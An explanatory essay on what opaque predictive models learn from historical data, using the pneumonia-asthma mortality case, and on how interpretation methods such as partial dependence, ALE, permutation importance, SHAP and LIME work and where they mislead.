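# Interpreting what opaque predictive models learn from historic data

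## What a predictive model learns and what it leaves unexplained

A predictive model is a rule fitted to records of past cases. It takes the measured properties of a new case, called features, and returns a forecast, such as a patient's chance of dying or tomorrow's ozone level over a city. Many of the most accurate models are opaque, meaning that people cannot see how inputs lead to a prediction by inspecting the model. These models are also called black boxes. Interpreting one involves both explaining the model, which means identifying the inputs or patterns that produce its predictions, and explaining the relationship, which means saying why the pattern exists in the world. A hospital study from the 1990s shows how much the two explanations can differ.

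Researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to know which patients with pneumonia could safely stay at home. Hospital care is expensive, and home can be safer for low-risk patients. The plan was to predict each patient's chance of dying, admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Each record held 46 findings from the start of the stay, such as age, heart rate, blood tests, chest X-ray results and whether the patient had asthma.

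One method produced if-then rules that a doctor could read. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), it learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general, even though doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that the physicians on the project thought the pattern was probably real. They explained that asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and seek care sooner, and that hospitals treat them as high-risk on arrival, often sending them straight to intensive care. In their view, this treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

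The rule was true of the records but dangerous as a guide to whom to admit. If a model scored asthmatics as low-risk, using its scores would favor sending them home without the care that had made them low-risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die under intensive care, 20% would die without it, and 10% of other pneumonia patients die. If every asthmatic in the records received intensive care, the records show the 5% and 10% death rates but not the 20%. A model fitted to these records will correctly rank asthmatics as being at lower risk of death than other patients. But if a hospital uses that ranking to send 100 asthmatics home, about 20 will die, compared with about 5 under intensive care.

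The physicians' account is plausible, but they reconstructed it from what they knew about how hospitals work. Nobody could have derived it from the models' data, because none of the 46 findings records a patient's treatment or admission to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues stated the explanation as fact in 2015, but Caruana kept the physicians' "probably" when he retold it in 2017.

### Fitting and testing

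Nothing had gone wrong in the fitting. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, sets out the procedure in its general form. An analyst has $n$ past cases, each a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ holds the features and $y$ is the outcome. A loss function $\ell$ measures how bad it is to predict $f(x)$ when the true outcome was $y$. From some class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate functions, the analyst picks the one with the lowest average loss over the records:

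$$f^* \in \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

In the pneumonia case, $x$ is the list of findings, and $y$ is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not. If a share $p$ of a group died and the model gives everyone in the group the same risk $c$, the average squared error is $p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$, which is smallest when $c = p$. For the invented asthmatics, $p = 0.05$, so the best prediction is 0.05, with an average loss of 0.0475. Predicting 0.20, the figure a doctor would want before sending an asthmatic home, gives an average loss of 0.070. Fitting therefore produces 0.05, which matches the death rate in the records, rather than the figure the doctor needs.

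The class $\mathcal{F}$ determines what kinds of pattern the procedure can find. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method in medicine, adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. A neural network passes the features through layers of small nonlinear units. Liang notes that even a network with one intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range if the layer has enough units. But a function flexible enough to fit any real pattern can also overfit, meaning that it fits the accidents of one batch of records and then fails on new cases.

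Analysts usually check a model on held-out data, records they did not use to fit it, by comparing its predictions with the actual outcomes. When records are scarce, they can use cross-validation. They split the records into, say, ten parts, fit the model on nine and test it on the tenth, then repeat the process until each part has been used for testing once.

Testing a model on held-out data can reveal failures before the model is used. In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) recalls a consulting project to forecast ozone in the Los Angeles Basin 12 hours ahead. The team had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables, and they fitted their equations on the first five years and tested them on the last two. The final predictor raised too many false alarms, and the project failed.

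The test, though, measures performance on new cases drawn from the same source as the old ones. Cooper and colleagues chose 4,352 test patients at random from the same 14,199, so the asthmatics in the test set had been treated in the same hospitals, under the same habits of care, as the asthmatics used for fitting. By this standard the rule learner did very well. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) reports that the clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients labelled low-risk. One set of rules gave that label to 1,521 of the test patients, of whom 15 died. But all 1,521 had been in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues do not mention the asthma rule, but they recognized that any model learned from these records assumes that inpatients with very low mortality would do no worse at home. They planned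 to check that assumption on a second set of data that included outpatients.

More held-out patients from the same hospitals would not have helped, because fitting and testing both compare $f(x)$ with $y$ without any term for why $x$ and $y$ go together. In the invented example, the model that predicts 0.20 for asthmatics scores worse than the other model by the same margin on the held-out data as in fitting.

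### Three questions to keep apart

Someone looking at an accurate model can ask three things about it:

1. What does the model use?
2. Does the pattern hold outside these records?
3. Why does the pattern hold?

We can see what a model uses without knowing whether the pattern would appear in other data or why it exists. In later work, Caruana and colleagues refitted the pneumonia data with a type of model that displays each feature's contribution as a graph. The graph for age has small jumps in predicted risk at 67 and 86. It shows how the model uses age, but it is much less certain whether the jumps would appear in other patients. The estimates around 86 are noisy, and the researchers suggest refitting on another sample to see whether that jump persists. They can only guess at why the jumps exist. Many people at that time retired at about 65, which may have changed their activity, their insurance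 and their readiness to see a doctor. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. The jumps could also come from overfitting or from correlation with something that nobody measured.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, distinguish predictive accuracy (how well a model approximates the relationships in the data) from descriptive accuracy (how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned). An interpretation can accurately describe a model that predicts poorly. They add that predictive accuracy is meaningful only if the test data resemble the population of interest, and that results from one hospital may not apply to others. They also say that interpretation methods cannot verify whether a relationship is causal, because they are not designed to distinguish causal from noncausal effects. A confounder,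 a factor that influences both a feature and the outcome, can produce the same pattern in the data as a cause would.

A pattern can also hold well beyond the records while the other two questions remain unanswered. AlphaFold 2 is a deep learning model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. According to Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, it has predicted more than 200 million structures, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction of them are very accurate. That is good reason to believe its next prediction, but Beisbart treats as unsettled whether the model gives anyone an understanding of how proteins fold.

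The questions are related because knowing the reason for a pattern helps to determine where it will hold outside these records. Caruana gives the example of an insurer that forecasts deaths in order to set prices. Asthmatics will continue to receive fast, aggressive care, so the asthma pattern will continue to hold, and including it improves the insurer's forecasts. But the pattern breaks as soon as a hospital acts on it in deciding whom to admit. The insurer and the hospital could have the same model and the same test results, so to tell their situations apart they need to know that treatment was keeping the death rate down.

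Caruana and colleagues write that their model learns which feature values go with high risk, and that "it is up to the human experts to infer the underlying causal reasons". They divided the work this way in 2015 and did not test whether anything other than a human expert could infer these reasons.

### Where opacity comes from

Logistic regression learned the same asthma pattern as the rule learner, so opacity did not cause the problem. The team could correct the regression by changing the weight on asthma from negative to positive or zero. They reasoned that the neural network had surely learned the pattern too, but they could not inspect it to confirm this. They also knew of ways to repair the network, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. However, they worried about other patterns they had not found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia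 also received aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home as well. The team therefore chose logistic regression over the neural network.

The accuracy lost by using logistic regression instead of the network depends on the data. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. On one dataset the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, a wide gap, but on the other the difference was about 0.02. The worry turned out to be well founded. When Caruana and colleagues fitted their readable model to the old data two decades later, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, which the original team had not noticed. Caruana's group suspected that the cause was again earlier and more aggressive care.

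The network was small by later standards. It had 63 inputs (the 46 findings, 17 of which were entered twice, as a number and as a category), eight hidden units and one output. Its roughly 600 weights would fit on a page or two, yet Cooper and colleagues already called it a black box and complained that it was difficult to inspect a trained network to see what it had learned.

Predictive models are hard to interpret partly because of their size. Nobody can hold 600 weights in mind, let alone the many more in a modern network. Readable rules have the same problem when there are many of them. The rule sets in the study averaged 204 rules, and a weighted vote decided the prediction when rules disagreed about a patient. A doctor could therefore understand each rule and still be unable to say offhand what the whole set would predict.

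Six hundred separate effects would be tedious to read, but the greater difficulty is that the features interact. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of all the inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function, and the output combines the eight results. The effect of changing one input therefore depends on the values of the others, and no single weight is "the effect of asthma". In the readable model of Caruana and colleagues, for example, the effect of age depends on whether the patient has cancer. The risk of dying rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest and falls with age, probably because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. This example involves only one pair of features, whereas 46 features make 1,035 pairs, 15,180 triples and about 70 trillion combinations of all sizes, and a flexible model can use any of them.

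Some inputs mean nothing on their own. Asthma is a named feature, so a doctor who hears that the model relies on it can immediately recognize this as odd. The brightness of a single pixel in a photograph can't be judged this way. The same pixel may fall on a cat's ear in one picture and on wallpaper in the next, and an arrangement of thousands of pixels is what predicts "cat". A reader with a perfect account of how the model treats every pixel would still be unable to name what the model had found.

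Breiman met an older version of this problem when the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which record how often fragments of each molecular weight appear when a molecule is broken apart. Reading a spectrum took a trained chemist and a lot of patience. Breiman studied the hallmarks of chlorine and turned them into 1,500 yes-or-no questions that applied to any spectrum, and a decision tree built on them reached 95% accuracy. People had named the tree's features before fitting it, whereas a neural network creates its own intermediate features during fitting. Liang observes that these typically have no meaning a person would recognise.

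### Older arguments about prediction and explanation

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and the conditions that came before it. If someone had made the same derivation before the event, it would have been a prediction. On this view, which was influential for a time in the philosophy of science, explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in timing.

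A dependable association is enough to predict an event but not to explain it. The barometer is the classic example. When its reading drops sharply, a storm usually follows, so a sailor does well to rely on it. But a fall in air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm, so forcing the needle back up would not improve the weather.

The asthma rule resembles the barometer, but acting on it makes it less reliable, because a hospital that follows the rule withdraws the treatment on which the rule depends. The barometer remains just as good a guide when a sailor reefs the sails, since doing so does not change the storm.

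Breiman made this distinction a point of dispute within statistics. He describes nature as a box that turns inputs $x$ into responses $y$. Analysts want to predict future responses and to learn something about how nature connects the two. One culture of statisticians, 98% of them by Breiman's estimate, assumes a form for the inside of the box, such as a linear equation with random noise, and then interprets the fitted parameters. The other culture treats the inside as unknown, looks for any function that predicts well, and judges it on held-out cases.

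Breiman objected that the majority's conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and may be wrong about nature if the model imitates it badly. One of his examples is a study of university salaries that fitted a linear regression with gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The coefficient for gender was statistically significant, and people took this as strong evidence of discrimination. The readable equation gave them false confidence about the reason, since hardly anyone had asked whether a linear equation described how the university set salaries. Breiman recommended more emphasis on prediction because he believed that an accurate opaque model can yield more reliable information about nature than a simple one that fits poorly. The asthma case counts against the most optimistic reading of this, since even the most accurate network would have learned the same misleading pattern.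 *Statistical Modeling: Returning to its roots*, a later comment on Breiman's essay, describes the boundary between the two cultures as very blurry, so the split may have faded.

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) describes why explanation and prediction are different goals. A scientific theory relates abstract things, such as trust or poverty, through some causal function $F$. Data contain only measurements of those things, and a statistical model relates the measurements through a function $f$. Someone who wants to explain uses the data to get $f$ as close as possible to $F$, while someone who wants to predict can use any $f$ that predicts the outcome $y$ well for new cases.

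These aims can favour different models even when the true theory is known. For squared error, the expected error on a new case splits into three parts:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{Var}(Y) + \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Var}(\hat f)$$

The first part of the prediction error is noise that no model can remove. The second, bias, comes from giving the model the wrong form. The last, estimation variance, comes from fitting the model to a limited sample. A model meant to explain needs low bias, but one meant to predict needs low total error, so accepting some bias can improve prediction if it reduces variance by more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that leaving out a weak but real cause adds 0.2 to the squared bias, while estimating its effect from a small sample would add 0.5 to the variance. The model that omits the cause predicts better, even though it is wrong about the causes. Better accuracy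 on held-out data is therefore weak evidence that a model includes the right causes.

Shmueli still sees a role for prediction in science. Large datasets contain patterns that nobody would have thought to propose, and a predictive model can reveal them as candidates for causal explanation. The Pittsburgh rule learner is a similar case. Its designers wanted a cheaper way to sort patients, but its output also gave physicians a sign that the care asthmatics were getting worked remarkably well.

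## Describing how a model uses its inputs

The Pittsburgh physicians could question the asthma pattern because one method had expressed it as a readable rule. The neural network produced no such rule, but they could still test it by running it on altered records. They could mark every patient as asthmatic and note the average predicted risk, then mark every patient as free of asthma and note it again. If the first average were lower, the network would have learned the pattern too.

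Most of the standard tools for describing an opaque model are refinements of this experiment. They require only the ability to compute $f(x)$ for any $x$ the analyst makes up, without access to the model's weights. They differ in which records they alter and how they average the results, and these differences can determine whether an input looks important or irrelevant. A useful first example is a model small enough that anyone can see what it does.

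### A model with two inputs

For example, a dataset might have 100 records with two yes/no inputs, A and B. Both are yes in 40 records and both are no in another 40. In 10 records only A is yes, and in the last 10 only B is. The model uses only A, and outputs 1 when A is yes and 0 when A is no.

An analyst who can't see inside the model might begin by comparing its average output for records with and without B. Among the 50 records where B is yes, A is yes in 40, so the average output is 0.8. Among the 50 where B is no, A is yes in 10, so the average is 0.2. B appears to raise the output by 0.6, although changing B would not change any prediction. The difference comes entirely from A, which usually has the same value as B.

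A curve of such raw averages is called a marginal plot. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, attributes its fault to omitted variables, because an input gets credit for the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. The 0.6 is still useful for guessing the model's output from B alone, where the best guess is 0.8 or 0.2, depending on B's value.

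### Partial dependence and individual curves

Partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is the asthma experiment in general form. Write $x_{i,-j}$ for all the features of record $i$ except feature $j$. The partial dependence of the model on feature $j$ at the value $v$ is

$$\text{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v, x_{i,-j})$$

The analyst sets feature $j$ to $v$ in every record, leaves the other features unchanged, runs the model on the altered records and averages the outputs. Repeating this for other values of $v$ produces a curve.

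With B set to yes in all 100 records, A is still yes in 50 of them, so the average output is 0.5. The average is also 0.5 with B set to no, so partial dependence correctly gives B an effect of zero. It is also correct for A, since the average rises from 0 to 1 when A is changed from no to yes.

*Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, applies the method to a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on real data to predict daily bicycle rentals. Predicted rentals rise with temperature up to about 20°C, level off, and drop slightly around 30°C. The curve for wind speed stays flat between 25 and 35 km/h, where Molnar would expect fewer people to cycle. Few days in the data were that windy, so the forest probably had too little to learn from. The curve may accurately describe a model that is wrong about windy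 days. Molnar explains that the relationship between an input and the prediction is causal for the model, because the analyst changes the input, but not necessarily for the world.

An average can also hide what happens to individual records. Suppose a second model, run on the same 100 records, outputs 1 when A and B agree and 0 when they differ. If B is set to yes in every record, the model outputs 1 for the 50 records where A is yes, and if B is set to no, it outputs 1 for the other 50. The partial dependence on B is flat at 0.5, as it was for the model that ignored B, even though changing B flips every prediction.

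Individual conditional expectation curves distinguish the agreement model from the original model. The documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, describes them as one line per record, whereas partial dependence shows only the average. As B changes from no to yes, 50 of the agreement model's lines rise and 50 fall, while all 100 of the original model's lines stay flat.

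The lines don't show which other feature decides their direction. With two inputs, an analyst can find out by coloring the lines according to A, but with dozens of inputs there are many candidates. In Molnar's chapter, a random forest predicts the sex of penguins from their body measurements, and the overall curve indicates that heavier birds are less likely to be female. Separate curves for each species show that this pattern is clear for Adélie penguins, while weight makes little difference for Chinstraps. Molnar had already thought of splitting by species. An analyst can also look for interactions by plotting two features at once, but covering every pair of features in the pneumonia data would take over a thousand plots, and these would still miss any pattern that depends on three features.

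### Accumulated local effects

When partial dependence set B to yes in every record, A and B differed in half of the altered records, compared with a fifth of the originals. This did no harm here, because such records occur in the original data and the model handles them like any others. It would do harm in Molnar's example, where an analyst sets everyone's height to two meters, including people who weigh less than 50 kg, to find how predicted walking speed depends on height. The training data include no such person, so the model's output for one could be anything.

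Suppose A and B are now readings spread evenly between 0 and 10, and they never differ by more than 1 in the records. The model returns A when the two readings are within 2 of each other. Outside that band it had no data to learn from, and it happens to return 100. At $B = 5$, partial dependence averages over records with A anywhere from 0 to 10, and 60% of them fall outside the band, so the average is 62. At $B = 0$ it is about 80, and at $B = 10$ about 82. The curve is a deep U, even though a small change in B makes no difference to the output for any real record. Raw averages fail in a different way, because they rise with B almost exactly as they rise with A.

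Apley designed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both faults, and later published the method with Jingyu Zhu. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a paper on rule-based prediction that uses ALE to display its fitted models, gives the steps:

1. Divide the observed range of feature $j$ into intervals with boundaries $q_0 < q_1 < \dots < q_L$. *BRP-GABLE* uses 20, placed at quantiles so that each holds about the same number of records.
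2. Take the records whose value of feature $j$ lies in one interval. Run the model on each of them twice, with the feature moved to the upper and then to the lower boundary, and average the differences.
3. Add up these average changes from the lowest interval to the highest.
4. Shift the finished curve up or down so that its average is zero.

If interval $l$ contains $n_l$ records, and $c$ is the constant that centers the curve, the height at boundary $q_k$ is

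$$\text{ALE}_j(q_k) = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_l} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{interval } l} \big[ f(q_l, x_{i,-j}) - f(q_{l-1}, x_{i,-j}) \big] - c$$

In the example with readings, take intervals one unit wide. A record with B between 4 and 5 has A between 3 and 6. Moving B to 4 or 5 keeps the readings within 2 of each other, so the model returns A both times and the difference is zero. The same happens in every interval, so the ALE curve for B is flat. For A, each interval adds 1, so its curve is the straight line that describes how the model behaves on its data.

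ALE avoids impossible combinations of inputs by changing each record only slightly. With a yes/no input, the only possible change is between no and yes, and it has to be applied to every record. ALE then gives the same results as partial dependence and can produce the same impossible combinations. Interactions are also a problem, because the effects in each interval come from different records. If the effect of B depends on A, the curve adds up effects from records with different values of A, so its total rise may not match how the prediction for any single record would change if B went from its lowest value to its highest.

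### Permutation importance

Partial dependence and ALE show the shape of an effect. Permutation importance measures how much of the model's accuracy depends on a feature. Breiman proposed it in 2001 for random forests, and it works for any model. The analyst measures the model's loss on held-out data, shuffles one column so that each record receives some other record's value, and measures the loss again. The importance is the increase:

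$$\text{PI}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_{\pi(i),j},\, x_{i,-j}),\, y_i\big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $\pi$ is a random reordering of the records.

This formula includes the outcome $y$, so the two-input example now needs one. Suppose the outcome always equals A, which gives the model a loss of zero. Shuffling A leaves its value unchanged half the time, so the squared error rises to 0.5. Shuffling B does not change the error. A therefore has an importance of 0.5 and B has an importance of zero.

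Suppose instead that the outcome always equals B. The model still outputs A, so it is wrong in the 20 mixed records and its loss is 0.2. Shuffling A raises the loss to 0.5, which gives A an importance of 0.3. Shuffling B still changes nothing, so B has zero importance even though it now completely determines the outcome. Permutation importance measures how much this model relies on an input, and that input may only be a stand-in for the one that determines the outcome.

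Even for a perfect model, a feature's measured importance depends on how the analyst removes it. In the earlier example, where the outcome equals A, shuffling A across all the records gives an importance of 0.5, but it also creates more mixed records than the data contain. Shuffling A only among records with the same value of B avoids this and gives 0.32. Dropping A and refitting gives only 0.16, the loss of a new model that predicts 0.8 or 0.2 from B. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that the first two kinds of measure often give drastically different results when inputs are highly correlated, as they usually are, and that each kind has serious shortcomings.

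A partial dependence curve can be flat for an input the model uses, so an analyst might also want permutation importance. The agreement model's curve for B is flat, but if the outcome is 1 exactly when A and B agree, shuffling B raises the loss from zero to 0.5.

### Dividing up a single prediction

A patient or a loan applicant usually wants to know about one prediction. Attribution methods divide that prediction among the model's input features, and the best known of them borrows from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among members who contribute unequally. Each member receives the average amount they add when they join, over every order in which the team could assemble. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied this to predictions under the name SHAP, with features as the team members. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP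 values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) calls SHAP by far the most widely used method for generating explanations in science.

Let $v(S)$ be the output to expect when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{j\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[ v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) \big]$$

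Each bracket is the amount feature $j$ adds to the prediction when one set of other features is already known. The values always add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output. Because the number of sets doubles with every added feature, software usually estimates the sum from a sample of sets.

A model can't run with an input missing, so the analyst has to decide what $v(S)$ means when some features are unknown. One option, the interventional version, fills in the missing features from randomly chosen records, ignoring the known ones. The other, the conditional version, fills them in only from records that share the known values. For a record where A and B are both yes, the original model gives these values:

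| Known inputs | Missing input set independently | Missing input conditioned on the known one |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ in one cell. When B is known to be yes, A is yes half the time if its value is drawn from any record, and 80% of the time if it is drawn only from records where B is yes.

Two features can join in two orders, and each order counts for half. In the independent column, A adds 0.5 in either order (from 0.5 to 1), so its share is 0.5, and B adds nothing. In the conditional column, A adds 0.5 if it comes first but only 0.2 if it comes second (from 0.8 to 1), averaging 0.35. B adds 0.3 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, averaging 0.15.

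Both divisions add up to 0.5, the gap between this prediction and the average. The interventional version assigns all of it to A, the only input the model uses, while the conditional version gives B almost a third. For a record where A is yes and B is no, the interventional version still gives 0.5 and 0, but the conditional version gives A 0.65 and B −0.15, so B gets negative credit for an output it can't affect.

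### Choosing the question first

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses nearly the same example, a model that returns its first input and ignores a second that is correlated with it, and concludes that the conditional version can mislead, especially when features are highly correlated. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dispute over whether a feature the model doesn't use should get credit for indirect influence. Some researchers want a method to detect such influence, because a lender's model that never receives an applicant's race may still follow race closely through the postcode. Others find it paradoxical to assign influence to a feature that could change without affecting the output. The paper finds serious problems with both versions. The conditional version requires a further model of how the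 features depend on one another, while the interventional version runs the predictive model on cases unlike any in the data.

The interventional values describe how the model's output responds when someone changes one input and leaves the rest alone. A rejected loan applicant who can change B but not A needs this version, which correctly indicates that changing B won't help. The conditional values reflect both the model and the data, and describe how much learning an input would improve a guess at the output. They can be the better choice for a scientist who fitted the model only to learn about the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) recounts a case in which researchers studying gene expression in a blood cancer recovered more of the true underlying variables with the conditional version. *True to the Model or True to the Data?*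 (2020) argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application.

No calculation can make this choice, since the model and the records are the same either way. A person has to decide what they want to know before running the software, but Selbæk and Hammer (2026) remark in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that people usually leave the choice at the library's default. The choice hardly mattered on their benchmark of tree-based models, because curves built from the two versions reproduced the models' predictions equally well. But that result is an average, and the choice can still matter for an individual applicant whose record resembles the A and B example.

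Even the conditional version can give weight to inputs that are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose one sensor picks up a signal plus noise, and a second picks up only the noise. The best model for predicting the signal subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading contains no information about the signal by itself, but the model is right to use it. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects results showing that both versions of SHAP, as well as permutation importance and partial dependence, can give weight to suppressors. These methods describe the model correctly, but they mislead a reader who takes "important to the model" to mean "related to the outcome". In medicine, that mistake could lead a researcher to pursue a biomarker that has nothing to do with the disease.

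### Combinations that never occur

If we remove the 20 mixed records, A and B are always equal. A model that outputs A and a model that outputs 1 only when both inputs are yes then agree on every record, so no test on data like these could tell them apart. But for a record with both inputs yes, interventional SHAP assigns 0.5 to A and 0 to B for the first model, and 0.25 to each input for the second. These values differ only because the method runs the models on mixed records, which the data no longer contain. Conditional SHAP assigns 0.25 to each input for both models. It uses only combinations that occur in the data, so it can't show that the first model never uses B.

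Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed an extreme example of this weakness, a function of two features whose data all lie on a ring. The function varies with the first feature around the ring, yet that feature's interventional SHAP value is exactly zero at every point on it. They did this by choosing suitable outputs for points off the ring, where there are no data. Scientists often average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the features with low averages, which here would mean discarding a feature that affects the output. The researchers note that others had earlier used the same weakness to make an unfair model look fair.

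They propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the values, which breaks the links between features and spreads the evaluation points over all combinations. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero at all of these points, the function does not need that feature, and they extend the guarantee to values that are small on average and to KernelSHAP, the usual approximation. This makes it safe to discard such a feature, but the values describe the model's normal behavior less well, because a feature can now score high for what the model does with unlikely combinations, such as a person who is two meters tall and weighs 50 kg.

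A Shapley value can also be zero for the more ordinary reason that an input's contributions cancel. For example, a model applied to the original 100 records might output 1 whenever A is yes. When A is no, it outputs 0 if B is yes and 2.5 if B is no. For a record where both are yes, A alone determines the output. The average output is 1.5, so learning A first lowers the expected output to 1, and learning B then changes nothing. Learning B first lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 0.5, and learning A then raises it to 1. A's contributions of −0.5 and +0.5 average to zero, while B's contributions of 0 and −1 average to −0.5.

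*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) builds models with the same property, in which the only relevant feature scores zero, and treats this as a flaw in SHAP. The paper calls a feature relevant if fixing it is enough to guarantee the prediction. Shapley's average measures something else, so the zero isn't a miscalculation. But few people who saw A at the bottom of a SHAP chart would guess that A alone had determined the output.

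### Baselines and neighborhoods

Every attribution compares a prediction with a reference. SHAP usually uses the model's average output, but other methods use a single reference case. Integrated Gradients, for example, adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists common references: a record of all zeros, the population mean, a random training record, and a blurred copy of the image.

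In the A and B example, when both inputs are yes, A's attribution depends on the single reference case used for comparison. A gets 1 if the reference has both inputs at no, and 0.5 if the reference is halfway between no and yes, where the model returns 0.5. If the reference is another record with both inputs at yes, A gets 0 because there is no difference to explain. Each answer is correct for its comparison. A doctor who asks why a patient is at high risk may mean compared with a healthy person, or with the others on the ward. If a chart of attributions omits the reference, readers can't tell which comparison it shows. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose a checklist for reporting them.

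LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, also requires the user to choose how wide a neighborhood around a record counts as local. It makes many slightly altered copies of the record, runs the model on them and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The slopes of the simple model serve as the explanation. For the model that outputs A, the simple model fits perfectly, with a slope of 1 for A and 0 for B. For a nonlinear model, the slopes depend on the width of the neighborhood, and the method has no rule for setting it.

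### How much of the model the descriptions carry

Selbæk and Hammer tested such descriptions by using them to rebuild the model's predictions. If a set of curves describes how a model uses its features, adding up the effects they show for a new record's features should come close to the model's prediction. They turned partial dependence, ALE, SHAP and LIME into one curve per feature and applied them to four types of model on 13 real datasets. Their score, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the model's predictions on held-out data that the rebuilt predictions reproduce.

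| Method | Curves added up as they stand | After rescaling each curve |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| ALE | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| SHAP | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Scrambling the curves pushed the scores below zero, so the test depends on what the curves contain. Rescaling improves LIME's scores the most, which suggests its curves have roughly the right shape but are too flat.

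SHAP's lead depends on correlation between features. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible summary of a model among all those that treat features one at a time. SHAP accordingly did slightly worse on artificial data with independent features. At a correlation of 0.85, the damage from unrealistic feature combinations depended on the type of model. Partial dependence still reproduced about 90% of the variation in the tree-based models, which can't output anything beyond the range of values in their leaves, but only 54% and 62% for a neural network and another smooth model. This is probably because smooth models extrapolate freely beyond their data, though Selbæk and Hammer did not test this directly. ALE did no better than partial dependence on the real datasets, even though Apley designed it for correlated features.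 Selbæk and Hammer suspect that ALE's trouble with interactions cancels out its advantage.

All four methods leave out interactions between features. On the classification datasets, the opaque models averaged an AUC of 0.917 in predicting the actual outcomes, while the predictors rebuilt from SHAP curves reached 0.895. A flexible model that only adds up single-feature effects, fitted directly to the outcomes, reached 0.900. On data like these, an analyst who plans to show people only one curve per feature could have fitted this simpler model instead, with almost no loss in AUC.

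### A limit on what attributions can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of methods and models, using attributions to predict a model's output in other cases can be no better than guessing. People tend to use them this way. If high blood pressure contributed +0.15 to a patient's risk score, for example, it seems natural to conclude that lowering the patient's blood pressure would lower the score.

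The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some baseline. It is linear if the attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of the attributions for each model. The theorem also requires a class of models flexible enough to include functions made of many straight pieces, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under these conditions, someone who sees only the attributions can, in the worst case, do no better than random guessing at certain questions about the model's behavior, such as whether the prediction rises or falls when a feature increases from its current value.

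A model with one input shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Model F outputs 0 up to $x = 0.1$, rises in a straight line to 1 at $x = 0.6$, and stays there. Model G, its mirror image, outputs 1 up to $x = 0.4$, falls in a straight line to 0 at $x = 0.9$, and stays there. At $x = 0.5$ both models output 0.8, and both have an average output of 0.65. Because there is only one feature, a complete method has to assign it $0.8 - 0.65 = 0.15$ in both cases. Yet a small increase in $x$ from 0.5 raises the output of F and lowers that of G.

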